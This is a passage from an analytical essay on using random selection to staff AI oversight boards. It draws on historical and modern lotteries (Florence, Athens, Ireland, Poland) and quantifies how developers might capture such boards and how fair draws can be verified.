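This is hard to settle, as conflicting accounts of the mid-1450s show. The city went back to drawing the Signoria from bags that the accoppiatori no longer managed. Machiavelli's *History of Florence*, written some seventy years later, presents this as Cosimo's shrewd choice, since the bags were full of his friends' names and he ran no risk, while ordinary people thought they had their liberty back. Robert Black's review of Najemy's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575* describes the same years as a near-collapse of Medici power, in which the legislative councils refused to renew the electoral controls and dismissed the chancellor, an old friend of Cosimo's. Cosimo approved a move to restore his own position only in 1458.

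If Black is right, a full bag of names was less safe than Machiavelli thought. Sintomer notes that the councils that resisted the Medici were also drawn by lot, but from much longer lists than the Signoria's. The Medici seem to have found it easier to control a pool of several hundred people than one that included much of the middle class. A pool of 120 accredited AI specialists is smaller than either of these.

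### A recruiter's friends and family

The Irish Citizens' Assembly had 99 members and considered abortion, climate change and other questions between 2016 and 2018. Nobody could apply to join; a polling company, RED C, recruited the members. Its interviewers were supposed to start at a random address in a district and knock at every *n*th door until they had filled their quotas for age, sex and social class.

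In February 2018 the Citizens' Assembly (2018) announced that seven members had been recruited outside the usual process. They were among 13 replacements recruited over Christmas, and one recruiter had found all seven by telephoning friends and family. According to RED C's audit, quoted by Newstalk, the recruiter had asked these contacts whether they knew anyone who fitted the criteria. The Assembly's staff discovered this through a random check, after the seven had voted at one weekend meeting about how to run referendums. The Assembly removed them, and The Irish Times' *Seven members of Citizens' Assembly removed* reported that the recruiter had been suspended.

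Because of seven people, the chair decided that the Assembly could no longer tell what its majority view was on four questions. One of these had passed with 52%, which would be 51 votes if all 99 members had voted. Without the seven, it might have been 44 out of 92. TheJournal.ie's *Dáil descends into row over Citizens' Assembly recruitment criticism* reports that politicians were soon shouting at one another about it in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament.

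The published accounts suggest that a recruiter took a shortcut, not that a faction planned it, so this was not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A faction could have used the same gap, though, and would have had many chances to do so. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* page records 53 replacements over the life of the 99-member body. An AI oversight body whose members serve for years will also lose some of them, and it needs to select their replacements as carefully as it selected the original members.

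The random check worked well because the fault was so common among the new members. A random check of three of the 13 would have found at least one of the seven 93% of the time. Interests that people keep to themselves are harder to check for. Members had to confirm that they were not advocates for any group campaigning on the Assembly's subjects, but this check relied largely on their word. The Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly member replaced after link to pro-choice group emerges* reports that, shortly after its first meeting, the Assembly replaced a man who had belonged to a pro-choice group.

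### Scarce experts and their shares

Few people chosen from the Irish electoral register had ties to a campaign, but many specialists in the most advanced AI have ties to its developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that "many" of these experts hold equity in the developers, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. They give no count, so their paper doesn't show whether a strict rule would exclude a fifth of the field or most of it. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They should know how scarce qualified people are, but they also have an interest in rules that their own colleagues can meet.

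Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise. The lead auditor could hold no direct equity in the company under audit, while other team members could hold it if they disclosed it. Cooling-off periods would prevent people from going straight from a company to auditing it, or from auditing it to a job there. Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Brundage and colleagues do not say how long a cooling-off period should last. Where a long one would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. They admit that a lead auditor might then be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings.

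Shareholdings also complicate eligibility. Someone with no direct stake in a developer may hold one through a fund, and former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice. A register of interests also misses the hope of a future job, which is the tie that worries people most about expert panels.

Suppose a strict rule excludes from the example pool anyone who owns shares in an AI developer or has worked for one in the past five years. It might remove 30 of the developer's 36 supporters, but also 50 of the 84 neutral people, leaving a pool of 40 with six supporters. Supporters would then hold an average of 1.35 seats instead of 2.7. If the rule also removes 15 of the 20 most able candidates, the average number of them on the board falls from 1.5 to about 1.1, which seems a reasonable trade. If it removes 19 of the 20, most boards will have none of them, and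 members may have to rely on the developer's claims about things they can't check themselves.

A loose conflict-of-interest rule keeps capable people in the pool but also admits people with ties to the industry. An oversight board could ease this tradeoff by adapting the subcontractor idea and letting people with conflicts explain the evidence to the board but not vote. They would still have a good deal of influence over what the members believe.

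Either mistake should become visible over time. If a rule is too strict, seats stay empty, the same few people serve repeatedly, and officials grant more and more exemptions. If it is too loose, the register will show a large share of members with money in the companies they review, or members will often take jobs at those companies soon after leaving the oversight body.

### Who accredits, and who can enter

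Somebody has to apply these rules. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors, overseen by a non-profit body that could withdraw licences and whose standards the government would approve. This would be better than letting developers approve their own reviewers, but people would have reason to influence the accrediting body's members, just as they had reason to influence the Florentine commission.

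If each candidate needs two-thirds of the votes to enter the pool, as in Florence, any group with just over a third can keep out every critic it dislikes. Letting any one of several separate accrediting bodies admit a candidate would remove that veto, but a company would then need only one friendly body to get its people in.

A test like the one Belloc and colleagues applied to surnames could help detect a biased accreditor. If candidates with similar qualifications pass far more often when they have worked for one developer, or far less often when they have criticised it, the accreditor should have to explain why. The test requires records of the candidates the accreditor rejected as well as those it accepted.

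Entry can be open to anyone who passes a test, or limited to people nominated by universities, professional societies and civil society groups. Nomination makes it harder to add many new people to the pool at once, but it gives the nominators the kind of power over the list that Florence's neighbourhood committees had. A developer that funds many of the nominators can influence the list without approaching any candidate. One warning sign would be that supposedly independent nominators keep proposing the same people or share a funder.

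The pool also depends on whether people can put themselves forward. Ireland refused applications because volunteers may have a reason for wanting a seat. An accreditor could likewise invite specialists at random from a broad list, such as everyone who has published on AI safety or security. Many will decline, and a developer can make it easier for people sympathetic to it to accept by giving them paid leave. A much higher acceptance rate among people with ties to one company would show this. Quotas can correct an imbalance in age or profession, but they do little to correct an imbalance in sympathies that nobody has recorded.

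A pool with open entry is the easiest to flood. A developer could pay for its supporters' training and test fees, encourage its former staff to apply, or, if the draw is among audit firms, help to set up a dozen small ones. The 36 supporters in the pool of 120 would need another 48 to make up half of it. In the pool of 40 left by the strict rule, another 28 would be enough. If the developer found 20 new supporters who satisfied the rules, its supporters' average would rise to 3.6 seats with the larger pool and 3.9 with the smaller one, so the strict rule would have made things slightly worse. Conflict rules therefore need to be combined with a limit on sudden growth, such as closing the register well before a draw or capping the number of people from one employer, as internet standards bodies do.

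A jump in applications from people who share an employer, a funder or a training course is the obvious sign of flooding. A developer can get a similar result less visibly by making neutral people ineligible. It might offer independent researchers ordinary small grants or consulting contracts, which then count as conflicts of interest. If 30 of the 84 neutral people accepted, the developer's supporters would average 3.6 seats without anyone joining the pool. Belloc and colleagues suspect something similar happened in Florence, where, from the late 1420s on, far more men failed the eligibility check because of unpaid taxes. Better tax records explain most of the rise, but the researchers can't rule out that officials used some of these debts to keep opponents out. An accreditor should therefore check who leaves the pool as well as who joins it, and who paid the people who left.

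## Running the draw: panel size, voting threshold, timing and proof of randomness

After an accreditor closes the list of candidates, someone has to decide how many people to draw, how many votes a decision should need, when to hold the draw, and how to convince outsiders that it wasn't rigged. Panel size and voting threshold are largely a matter of arithmetic.

### The chance of a captured board

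A fair draw gives the developer's 36 supporters in the example pool of 120 an average of 2.7 of the nine seats, but the average doesn't show how often they get the five they need for a majority. Suppose a pool contains *N* people, *K* of them supporters of the developer, and the board has *n* seats. The chance that the board includes exactly *k* supporters follows the hypergeometric distribution:

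P(*k*) = C(*K*, *k*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from a group of *a*. The top of the fraction counts the boards with exactly *k* supporters, and the bottom counts all possible boards.

There are 376,992 ways to choose five supporters from the 36, and 1,929,501 ways to choose the other four members from the 84 neutral people. So about 727 billion of the 10.5 trillion possible boards, just under 7%, have exactly five supporters. Boards with six or more add a little over 2%, so the developer gets a majority 9.0% of the time. A friendly appointer could have given it a majority every time, but 9% is still high for a body that decides whether dangerous systems go on sale.

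A developer's chance of a majority changes much faster than its average number of seats. The strict conflict-of-interest rule that left six supporters in a pool of 40 halved their average but cut their chance of a majority from 9.0% to about 0.1%. The case for strict rules is therefore much stronger than it looks from the averages alone. A developer that replaced 36 neutral people in the larger pool with its own supporters would double its average and raise its chance of a majority to 74%.

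Requiring more than five votes makes it harder for the developer's supporters to pass a decision on their own, but easier for them to block one.

| Votes needed | Chance that supporters can pass a decision alone | Chance that supporters can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 2.1% | 26.4% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.3% | 54.2% |

The relevant column depends on what happens if the board does nothing. If a new model must stay off the market until six members approve it, the developer needs six supporters and gets them 2.1% of the time. If the model goes on sale unless six members vote to stop it, the developer needs only four supporters and gets them 26.4% of the time. A high threshold therefore protects the public when the board grants permission, but it protects the developer when the board issues orders or penalties. A body that does both could use a different threshold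 for each. The drawback of a high threshold for approval is that a rival company with four supporters on the board could hold up a safe model.

These figures are only the chance of complete control, so they understate the developer's influence. If a board decides by simple majority and the developer has four supporters on it, the developer needs to persuade only one of the five neutral members, who may honestly agree with it.

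The risk also builds up over time. If a new board is drawn from the same pool for each of ten terms, the chance that the developer controls at least one of them is about 61%. Requiring six votes reduces this to 19%. Shorter terms would not change the expected share of time the developer is in control, which stays at 9%, but they would give it more chances to control at least one board. Control of one board would be tolerable if the next board could undo the damage, but it can't if the captured board allowed a company to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone may have copied them by then.

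A developer might wait for a friendly board before submitting its most controversial model. Drawing the board after submission would prevent this, as long as the same board also heard any resubmission. Otherwise the developer could withdraw its application if it disliked the board and resubmit to get a new one.

### How many people to draw

A larger panel is more likely to resemble the pool, which helps only if the developer's supporters make up less than half of the pool.

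| Seats | 36 supporters of 120 | 48 of 120 | 72 of 120 | 84 of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.4% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 78.6% |
| 9 | 9.0% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 91.0% |
| 15 | 3.9% | 19.8% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| 21 | 1.6% | 15.2% | 84.8% | 98.4% |

With 36 supporters in the pool, going from nine seats to 21 cuts the chance of a captured majority by more than four-fifths. With 48 supporters, the same change reduces the chance much less, and with 72 it increases it. An accreditor who is unsure whether the pool is sound shouldn't count on a bigger board to make up for a bad pool.

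Larger boards also cost more and draw more members from a small pool. A board of 21 would employ more than a sixth of the pool at once, which is a problem if members must also avoid paid work for AI developers. For a board of technical specialists, raising the approval threshold from five votes to six gives most of the protection of a larger board without requiring more members. Citizens are much less scarce, so juries drawn from the public can be far larger.

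### Drawing jurors on the morning of the trial

These calculations cover only people who favoured the developer before the draw. In 54% of draws, the developer has at least three supporters on the nine-seat board, so it needs to win over at most two more members. How easily it can do that depends partly on how long it has between learning the members' names and the vote. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone accept in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* that drawing lots can prevent bribes and threats, but only if the people drawn start work immediately and outsiders' access to them is restricted or monitored.

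The courts of ancient Athens came close to meeting both conditions. *The Athenian Constitution*, written by Aristotle or possibly one of his students, describes a typical morning at the courts in the 320s BC. Men over thirty could serve as jurors if they owed the state nothing and still had their civic rights. Those who wanted to serve went to the entrance for their tribe, one of the ten groups into which Athens divided its citizens.

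1. Each man dropped a boxwood ticket with his name on it into one of ten chests, and a servant shook the chests.
2. An official drew one ticket from each chest. The man whose ticket came out hung up the rest from that chest in a row. Athens chose him by lot too, because a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the order.
3. The official then drew black and white dice one by one. Each die decided the fate of five tickets, and a white one meant that all five men would serve. The Athenians used an allotment machine called a *kleroterion* for this.
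4. Each chosen juror drew a counter with the letter of a court on it and showed it to the official. He received a staff in that court's colour, so anyone who slipped into a different court would stand out.
5. When the courts were full, officials drew lots to decide which magistrate would preside in which court.

A litigant could not know beforehand which jurors he would face, and the magistrate in charge of his case learned which court he would preside over only after the courts were full. Aristotle explains several of these steps, including one meant to stop anyone from gathering jurors of his choice in a particular court. The men who timed the speeches and counted the votes were also chosen from among the jurors by a last-minute draw.

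The large juries gave further protection. Most courts had 500 jurors, and the most important cases went before 1,000 or 1,500. Smaller private disputes went to 201 or 401. If 45% of the available men favoured one side, that side would have a majority on a nine-man jury 38% of the time, but on a jury of 500 only about 1% of the time. To bribe a jury of 500 after the draw, someone would have had to approach a great many men in public within a few hours. The jurors also voted in secret, with bronze ballots that looked alike when held by the ends, so a briber could not check how the men he had paid voted.

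A change in who awarded public contracts suggests that Athenians valued the timing of the lot as well as the lot itself. The Council of 500, whose members were chosen by lot for a year, prepared business for the citizens' assembly. It also used to choose the plans for public buildings and award the contract for the robe of the goddess Athena. Athens later gave both of these jobs to a court jury, also chosen by lot, because people thought the Council had shown favouritism. The lot alone had evidently not been enough. The obvious difference is that interested parties had a year to get to know the councillors, although a jury also had fewer other matters to trade favours over.

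Reviewing an AI model takes weeks, so an oversight body can't copy the Athenian timetable exactly. It could draw 27 people to study the evidence and then, on the day of the decision, draw nine of them to vote. A bribe paid to one of the 27 before that day would have only a one in three chance of reaching a voter. The developer could still try to persuade all 27, but would have to do so in front of many people who might object. Each case would also need three times as many people.

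### Checks before and after office

Officials who served for a year were easier to approach, and Athens watched them more closely. The outgoing Council examined the nine archons, who were among the city's senior officials, and the men chosen by lot for the next Council. Anyone it rejected could appeal to a court. In each tenth of the year, the assembly voted on whether officials were doing their jobs properly, and ten auditors, whom the Council drew by lot from its own members, checked accounts. After an official passed his audit, anyone had three days to bring a fresh complaint, which could go to a jury. Parker takes this as evidence that a state can hold its leaders to account without elections.

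Checking members after they are drawn gives bribers time to approach them. Athens punished unqualified men who had served as jurors rather than examining jurors at length on the morning of a trial. An AI oversight body would do better to vet everyone in the pool in advance, so that members could start work within hours of the draw. It could review members' finances after they left, when rewards for a helpful vote are most likely to appear.

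Athens elected its generals and other military officers, the treasurer of military funds and the superintendent of the water supply, rather than choosing them by lot. Generals could serve any number of times, while a man could hold most other offices only once. The assembly held regular votes of confidence in officials, including generals, and a general who lost one went on trial. An AI oversight body could make a similar exception for its chief technical adviser, with members drawn by lot voting frequently on whether to keep the adviser.

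Small pools also caused trouble. Athens once divided some offices among its local districts before drawing lots, and the districts sold them. The city responded by drawing lots from the whole tribe, a much larger group, but left seats on the Council and the posts of dockyard guards to the districts.

Historians disagree about why Athens relied so much on lots. Delannoi and colleagues describe two readings. In one, citizens believed they all had an equal claim to public office, and a lot was the fair way to share it out. In the other, which Dowlen favours, the lot kept any faction from controlling appointments. Delannoi and colleagues call this second reading arguable for Athens and are more confident that it applies to the republics of northern Italy. Parker similarly links the Athenian lot to democratic values and the Italian one to keeping factions in check.

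The purpose seems clear for the courts, at least, because Aristotle states it. He gives no such reason for the ordinary offices, and a ban on holding the same office twice would fit either reading. The disagreement matters to modern designers because, if the Athenians mainly wanted to share out offices fairly, the survival of their system does not show that lots prevented capture. Aristotle also describes the courts' precautions without measuring how much bribery they stopped, so Athens is more useful as a source of designs than as evidence that they work.

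### How outsiders can check a draw

The Athenians could watch their draws, and Venice had a boy draw the lots when it chose its doge. A ceremony reassures the people who see it, but most people now would have to trust a video or a computer. Organisers can do better by letting anyone recalculate the result.

The usual method uses a seed, a number that determines the whole result, and a hash function. A hash function is a public formula that turns any text into a long number that looks random. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different number. The organisers first publish a numbered list of the pool and announce where the seed will come from, such as the winning numbers of three national lotteries on a date two weeks away. On that date, they combine the seed with each person's number on the list and run each combination through the function. The nine people with the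 lowest results get the seats. Anyone with a computer can repeat the calculation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, selects its nominating committee in much the same way.

The order of these steps is essential because an organiser who can still edit the list after the lottery numbers come out could change the spelling of one name, look at the new board, and repeat until the developer has a majority. Since 9% of boards have such a majority, this would take about eleven attempts on average. Repeating a draw because of a supposed technical fault is just as dangerous. If an organiser can throw out two results and keep the third, the developer's chance of a majority rises from 9% to 25%. What happens if a lottery is cancelled or a selected person declines should therefore be set out in the rules in advance. The natural replacement for someone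 who declines is the next name on the calculated list.

People who don't trust any single source of randomness can combine several. Suppose a regulator, a university and a consumer group each choose a secret number from 0 to 119. They add the three together, divide by 120 and use the remainder. If even one of them chose at random and kept the number secret, all 120 results are equally likely, whatever the other two did. The same method works with the much larger numbers that a real seed needs.

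Each participant first publishes a hash of its number, so that nobody can choose a number in response to the others. The number it later reveals must match the hash. Participants add a long random string before hashing, to keep others from finding the number by testing every possibility against the hash. The last participant to reveal can still work out the result before anyone else and, if it dislikes the result, claim to have lost its number. If the organisers then go ahead without that number, the participant has in effect chosen between two draws, which raises a developer's chance of a majority from 9% to 17%. Organisers can reduce the problem with heavy penalties for failing to reveal, or by having participants deposit their numbers in pieces with several trustees who can reconstruct a missing one. Such methods could let members who distrust one another run a draw without an organiser.

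When everyone can check a lottery, everyone normally learns who won. Cryptographic sortition, which the Algorand blockchain uses to choose the people who approve its transactions, keeps the winners secret until they vote. Each person in the pool has a secret key, a long number that only she knows, and publishes a matching public key. When the seed comes out, her computer combines it with her secret key to produce a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. If the number is low enough, she has a seat. Nobody else can calculate the number, and she can't alter it because only one number fits her key and the seed. She reveals the proof when she casts her vote, and by then it is too late to bribe her.

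For an AI oversight body this has several disadvantages. The size of the board would vary, since each of the 120 people would have a separate 7.5% chance of a seat. It would average nine members but have exactly nine only about one time in seven. Members who don't know one another's names can't discuss the evidence, and nobody would notice if a member who found a case awkward kept quiet. Secrecy also protects only people who want to keep the secret. A developer could publicly offer to reward anyone who shows it a valid proof and then votes its way, and its existing supporters would need no reward. The method seems more useful for a single yes-or-no vote than for a board that sits for years.

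### Poland's lottery for judges

A Polish law passed in July 2017 requires courts to assign cases to judges by a draw, a system people in Poland have argued about for years. The Ministry of Justice, part of the executive, developed the software, known by its Polish initials SLPS, and the minister wrote the rules. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, the source code is not public, and neither the parties to a case nor the judge can verify how the software works.

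Campaigners sued for access to the algorithm that randomly assigns Polish court cases to judges. In 2018 a Warsaw court refused to treat it as public information, according to DELab UW's *The Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information*. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* reports the court's reasoning that outsiders who knew the algorithm might interfere with the draw, so specialised bodies such as the state audit office should inspect it instead. The campaigners appealed and won in July 2021, when a higher court ruled that the algorithm was public information, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland*. The ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams. Moje Państwo, the foundation that brought the appeal, says only an expert can interpret them.

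The Warsaw court's worry makes sense only for a badly designed lottery, because someone who has read the code can predict the draw only if the seed is predictable. If nobody can know the seed in advance, the organisers can publish everything else. Publishing the code would not be enough to show that the draws were fair, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the ministry's computers were running that code or what information court staff had typed in. Publishing the seed and the list of eligible judges for each draw would let people check the results without trusting the software.

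There is good evidence that the system made mistakes. Poland's Supreme Audit Office, as quoted by DELab UW, found that defects had kept the project from achieving its aim of random and even assignment by the end of the audit. Mazur (2025), a deputy justice minister, told parliament that errors in the first year were serious and significantly affected who got which case. He listed nine faults found since December 2023 and called none of them critical. One left absent judges out when a court divided up a colleague's cases, which affected the assignments until the ministry fixed it. Another let a particular sequence of steps cut a panel of three judges to one, though the ministry knew of no court where this had happened. Mazur also wrote that court staff would always have to enter some settings by hand. By then the ministry had commissioned a security audit that included the source code.

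The evidence of deliberate manipulation is much thinner. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) reports that the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, citing IT specialists, said one person in the ministry had been able to determine who got which case. He said judges had nicknamed the system the "ziobrolotek", after a former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, and a Polish lottery. Żurek gave no example of a manipulated case, and he was arguing for his own changes to the system at the time. Some judges complained of getting far more cases than their colleagues, but a faulty program could also cause that. According to the Eticas Foundation, nobody had statistically tested whether the assignments were random.

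Such a test would be fairly easy with the right records. Suppose ten judges in a court are equally eligible for ten politically sensitive cases, and one of them gets five. A fair draw would give a particular judge five or more about once in 600 times. But researchers would have to decide which cases were sensitive before looking at who got them, and know who was eligible on each day. If the draws were fair, the ministry could clear itself of suspicion with little effort by releasing those records.

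Under Żurek's changes, the software has to draw only the lead judge on panels of three. The Polish Ministry of Justice says that court presidents may assign the other two by fixed and open rules, such as following an alphabetical list as cases arrive. The ministry credits the change with speeding up cases in large courts and reports almost no complaints after a year. In November 2025, however, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the minister could not replace a draw that the law requires. According to the tribunal's *The Minister of Justice's Regulation amending the Regulation* (2025), he had let the heads of court divisions name judges instead. An alphabetical list is easy to check but also easy to predict, so someone who can choose when to file a case may be able to choose two of its three judges, a majority of the panel.

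Exemptions can also keep important cases out of a draw. Surveillance requests from the police and other services do not go through SLPS. The Polish Commissioner for Human Rights (2026) accepts this for urgent requests but sees no justification for exempting every request. AI developers would have good reason to seek a similar exemption for "urgent" releases, so an oversight body could draw a reserve panel in advance to hear such cases.

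People can also interfere just before a fair draw. EU Law Radar describes how a Warsaw court's administrators took cases away from one judge, and SLPS then drew another. The court that referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice believed the administrators had no legal grounds to remove the cases. In March 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that EU law permits random assignment by software if there are safeguards against interference, but forbids administrators to withdraw cases from a judge without set criteria and stated reasons. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the Court of Justice accepted in its ruling of 15 October that a court can be independent and lawfully established after such a reassignment, where the first judge had asked to give up the cases. It also called for transparent rules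 that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

The same trick would work on the example board. Suppose a draw gives the developer four supporters, one short of a majority. If it can force out a neutral member, perhaps through a trivial complaint about conflicts of interest, a fair draw for the replacement has a 29% chance of giving it a fifth supporter. If that fails and it can force out a second neutral member, its overall chance of a majority rises to about half. Outsiders could verify every draw and find nothing wrong, so the rules for removing members need to be as strict and public as the rules for drawing them.

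## Selecting a representative citizens' assembly from volunteers

The draws described so far give everyone in the pool the same chance of selection. Organisers of citizens' assemblies rarely want that, because people who volunteer differ from people who don't. They add quotas, which set a minimum or maximum number of seats for people with a given characteristic. Quotas make a panel more like the population, but they give some volunteers a much better chance of selection than others, and organisers often have to rely on what volunteers report about themselves.

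### Why quotas reward lying

Selection usually takes two steps. Organisers first send thousands of invitations to people picked at random. In countries such as Germany, local authorities hold the addresses, so organisers must first choose a limited number of cities. *City Sampling for Citizens’ Assemblies*, by Gölz, Maly and colleagues, studies this problem. The people who accept form the pool and report their age, education and other characteristics. An algorithm then picks a random panel that meets every quota. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, by Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. The same panel might also need 30 to 36 members with a college degree.

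Suppose 100 people volunteer for 20 seats, and the organisers reserve exactly two seats for a group with only two members in the pool, so both are certain of a seat. The other 98 volunteers share 18 seats, so each has an 18.4% chance. If one of them falsely claims to belong to the group, three people compete for its two seats, each with a 66.7% chance. The real members then hold an average of 1.3 seats between them instead of two.

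Other volunteers would also have reason to lie. Lying improves a volunteer's chance of selection until eight of them have done it. At that point, ten people compete for the two reserved seats, and everyone in the pool has a 20% chance. The official record would still list two members of the group on the panel, but the real members would hold only 0.4 seats on average.

A better selection algorithm can't fix this case, because a liar's form looks the same as a real member's. A larger pool helps, though. With 1,000 volunteers, of whom 20 belong to the group, the same lie raises a person's chance of selection from 1.8% to 9.5%.

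In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) distinguish three goals a volunteer might have for lying: to improve her own chance of selection, to reduce somebody else's, or to win more seats for her group. A company trying to capture an assembly would mostly want more seats for its supporters, and wouldn't care which of them were selected.

### Leximin, Minimax and Goldilocks

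With several quotas at once, the algorithm usually has some freedom in how it distributes the chances. Leximin makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which makes this sum as small as possible:

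max(*π*) / avg(*π*) + *γ* × avg(*π*) / min(*π*)

Here *π* is the list of everyone's chances. The first fraction grows when somebody's chance is far above the average, and the second grows when it is far below. The number *γ* (gamma) sets how much the second fraction counts, and Baharav and Flanigan mostly set it to 1.

An example adapted from theirs shows how much the choice of rule matters. A panel of 20 must have ten graduates and ten non-graduates, and ten urban and ten rural members. The 1,000 volunteers include 499 urban graduates, 250 rural graduates, 250 urban non-graduates and one rural non-graduate. Meeting both quotas requires equal numbers of urban graduates and rural non-graduates. The panel can therefore include at most one urban graduate, and only if it also includes the one rural non-graduate.

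| Rule | The rural non-graduate | Each urban graduate | An urban graduate who poses as a rural non-graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Minimax | 4.0% | 0.008% | 4.0% |
| Goldilocks (*γ* = 1) | 44.7% | 0.09% | 31.6% |

Leximin selects the rural non-graduate every time, because that is the only way to raise the urban graduates' very low chances. An urban graduate who guesses this can go from a 0.2% chance of selection to certainty by giving two false answers on the form. Minimax gives the liar no better chance than most of the pool, but it leaves each honest urban graduate with a chance of about 0.008%. Goldilocks falls between the two, but a liar still gains a great deal.

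Organisers had good reason to adopt Leximin. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) compared it with an older method on data from ten assemblies in Europe and North America. In nine of them, the older method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. Under Leximin, the lowest chances were between 26% and 65% of what an equal draw would have given. Its weakness is that it raises low chances without limiting high ones.

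### What the proofs and tests show

Baharav and Flanigan prove that, under Goldilocks, a group of *c* liars among *n* volunteers can raise a member's chance of selection by at most an amount on the order of √*c*/*n*. Under Leximin the gain can be on the order of *c*/*n*. If one volunteer in a hundred lies, √*c*/*n* falls tenfold as the pool grows from 1,000 to 100,000, while *c*/*n* stays the same. Both expressions leave out constant factors, so they describe how the gain changes as the pool grows but not how large it is.

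The proof covers the worst case, in which the liars know the algorithm and everyone else's answers and can claim anything. It requires that every volunteer fit on at least one valid panel. Every combination of characteristics in the honest pool, such as "rural female graduate under 30", must also belong to more people than the panel has seats, and the number of liars can't exceed the difference. Even then, the √*c*/*n* limit applies only if the smallest of these groups is still fairly large after the liars have left it. Neither of the examples above meets these conditions, and few real pools would, because a form with six or seven questions divides a few hundred volunteers into many tiny groups.

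The tests on real data are therefore more useful than the theorem. Baharav and Flanigan ran the rules on nine anonymised pools of volunteers from past assemblies. In seven, Goldilocks brought both the lowest and the highest chance of selection within 10% of the best possible. Leximin's highest chance was up to 3.5 times the best possible, and Minimax left at least one volunteer with practically no chance in eight of the nine. In four pools, the quotas were so tight that at least one volunteer was certain to be selected under every rule.

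The researchers also simulated a liar who answered each question with whichever answer was scarcest in the pool relative to its quota. In two of the three pools reported, the liar gained far less under Goldilocks than under a close relative of Leximin. In the third, the quotas meant that at least one particular volunteer had to be selected under any rule. When the researchers enlarged that pool by duplicating everyone in it, the liar's gain fell under Goldilocks but not under the other rule.

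### Making the panel as random as possible

*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes a newer approach, which maximises entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is, rather than equalising people's chances. If *p*(*P*) is the chance of drawing panel *P*, the entropy is −Σ *p*(*P*) log *p*(*P*), summed over the panels that meet the quotas. It is highest when all of those panels are equally likely. Organisers could get the same result by drawing 20 names from the whole pool, checking the quotas, and repeating until a draw met them, but that would take far too long. The algorithm, MaxEntropy, instead counts valid panels and uses the counts to draw one so that each is equally likely. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real lotteries.

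In the example with the urban graduates, MaxEntropy does slightly worse than Goldilocks, giving the rural non-graduate a 46% chance of selection and the liar 38%. It does better in larger pools. If there were 100,000 volunteers, with the large groups in the same proportions and still only one real rural non-graduate, the liar would have about a 0.8% chance under MaxEntropy, 3% under Goldilocks and 100% under Leximin.

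De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, for a panel of fixed size, the most a liar can gain under MaxEntropy shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of volunteers. This is the best possible rate. The proof requires the pool to have enough large groups to fill one valid panel, which is an easier condition to meet than the one for Goldilocks because the other groups can be tiny. But the constant factor in the proof is enormous. The proof limits anyone's chance of selection to *k*/(*κ*^*k* × *n*), where *k* is the number of seats and *κ* (kappa) is roughly the share of the pool in the smallest of the large groups. With 20 seats and a *κ* of one quarter, this limit drops below 100% only when there are more than 20 trillion volunteers. MaxEntropy may resist lying much better than the proof guarantees, but the tests on real lotteries did not include liars.

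In those tests, MaxEntropy was less fair than Leximin but produced more diverse panels. Across 47 lotteries, the lowest chance of selection for anyone in the pool averaged 3.4% under MaxEntropy and 8.0% under Leximin. On a measure of how many different combinations of characteristics a panel contains, MaxEntropy scored 0.91, Leximin 0.82 and Goldilocks 0.83. The researchers also removed quotas one characteristic at a time to see how often the panels would have met the missing quota by luck. In many cases the usual versions of Leximin and Goldilocks never did, because they choose from a short list of panels. MaxEntropy met the missing quotas more often, which is useful for a subject like AI, where organisers can't foresee every characteristic that might matter.

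A second version of the algorithm gives each volunteer the same chance of selection as Leximin or Goldilocks would, and otherwise makes the selection as random as possible. It had nearly the same diversity as MaxEntropy but was slower, and it finished only 43 of the 86 lotteries when using Goldilocks' chances.

### A public lottery over a list of panels

Few people can check such an algorithm, so some organisers hold the last stage of selection in public. The algorithm produces a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, that all meet the quotas. The organisers publish the list with code numbers in place of names, then draw three numbered balls to choose a panel. A volunteer who finds her code on 37 of the panels knows she has a 3.7% chance of being selected. Baharav and Flanigan found that fitting Goldilocks to a list of 1,000 panels hardly changed the highest and lowest chances it gave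 volunteers.

This check has a serious gap, because individual chances do not show who will sit with whom. For the nine-seat example board, a dishonest organiser could publish 1,000 panels, 540 with five of the developer's 36 supporters on each and 460 with none. Each of the 120 people in the pool would appear on exactly 75 panels, giving everyone the same 7.5% chance as in a fair draw. But the developer's supporters would hold a majority 54% of the time instead of 9%. People who counted their own appearances would find nothing wrong, and outsiders who saw only code numbers couldn't tell which panels had a majority of supporters.

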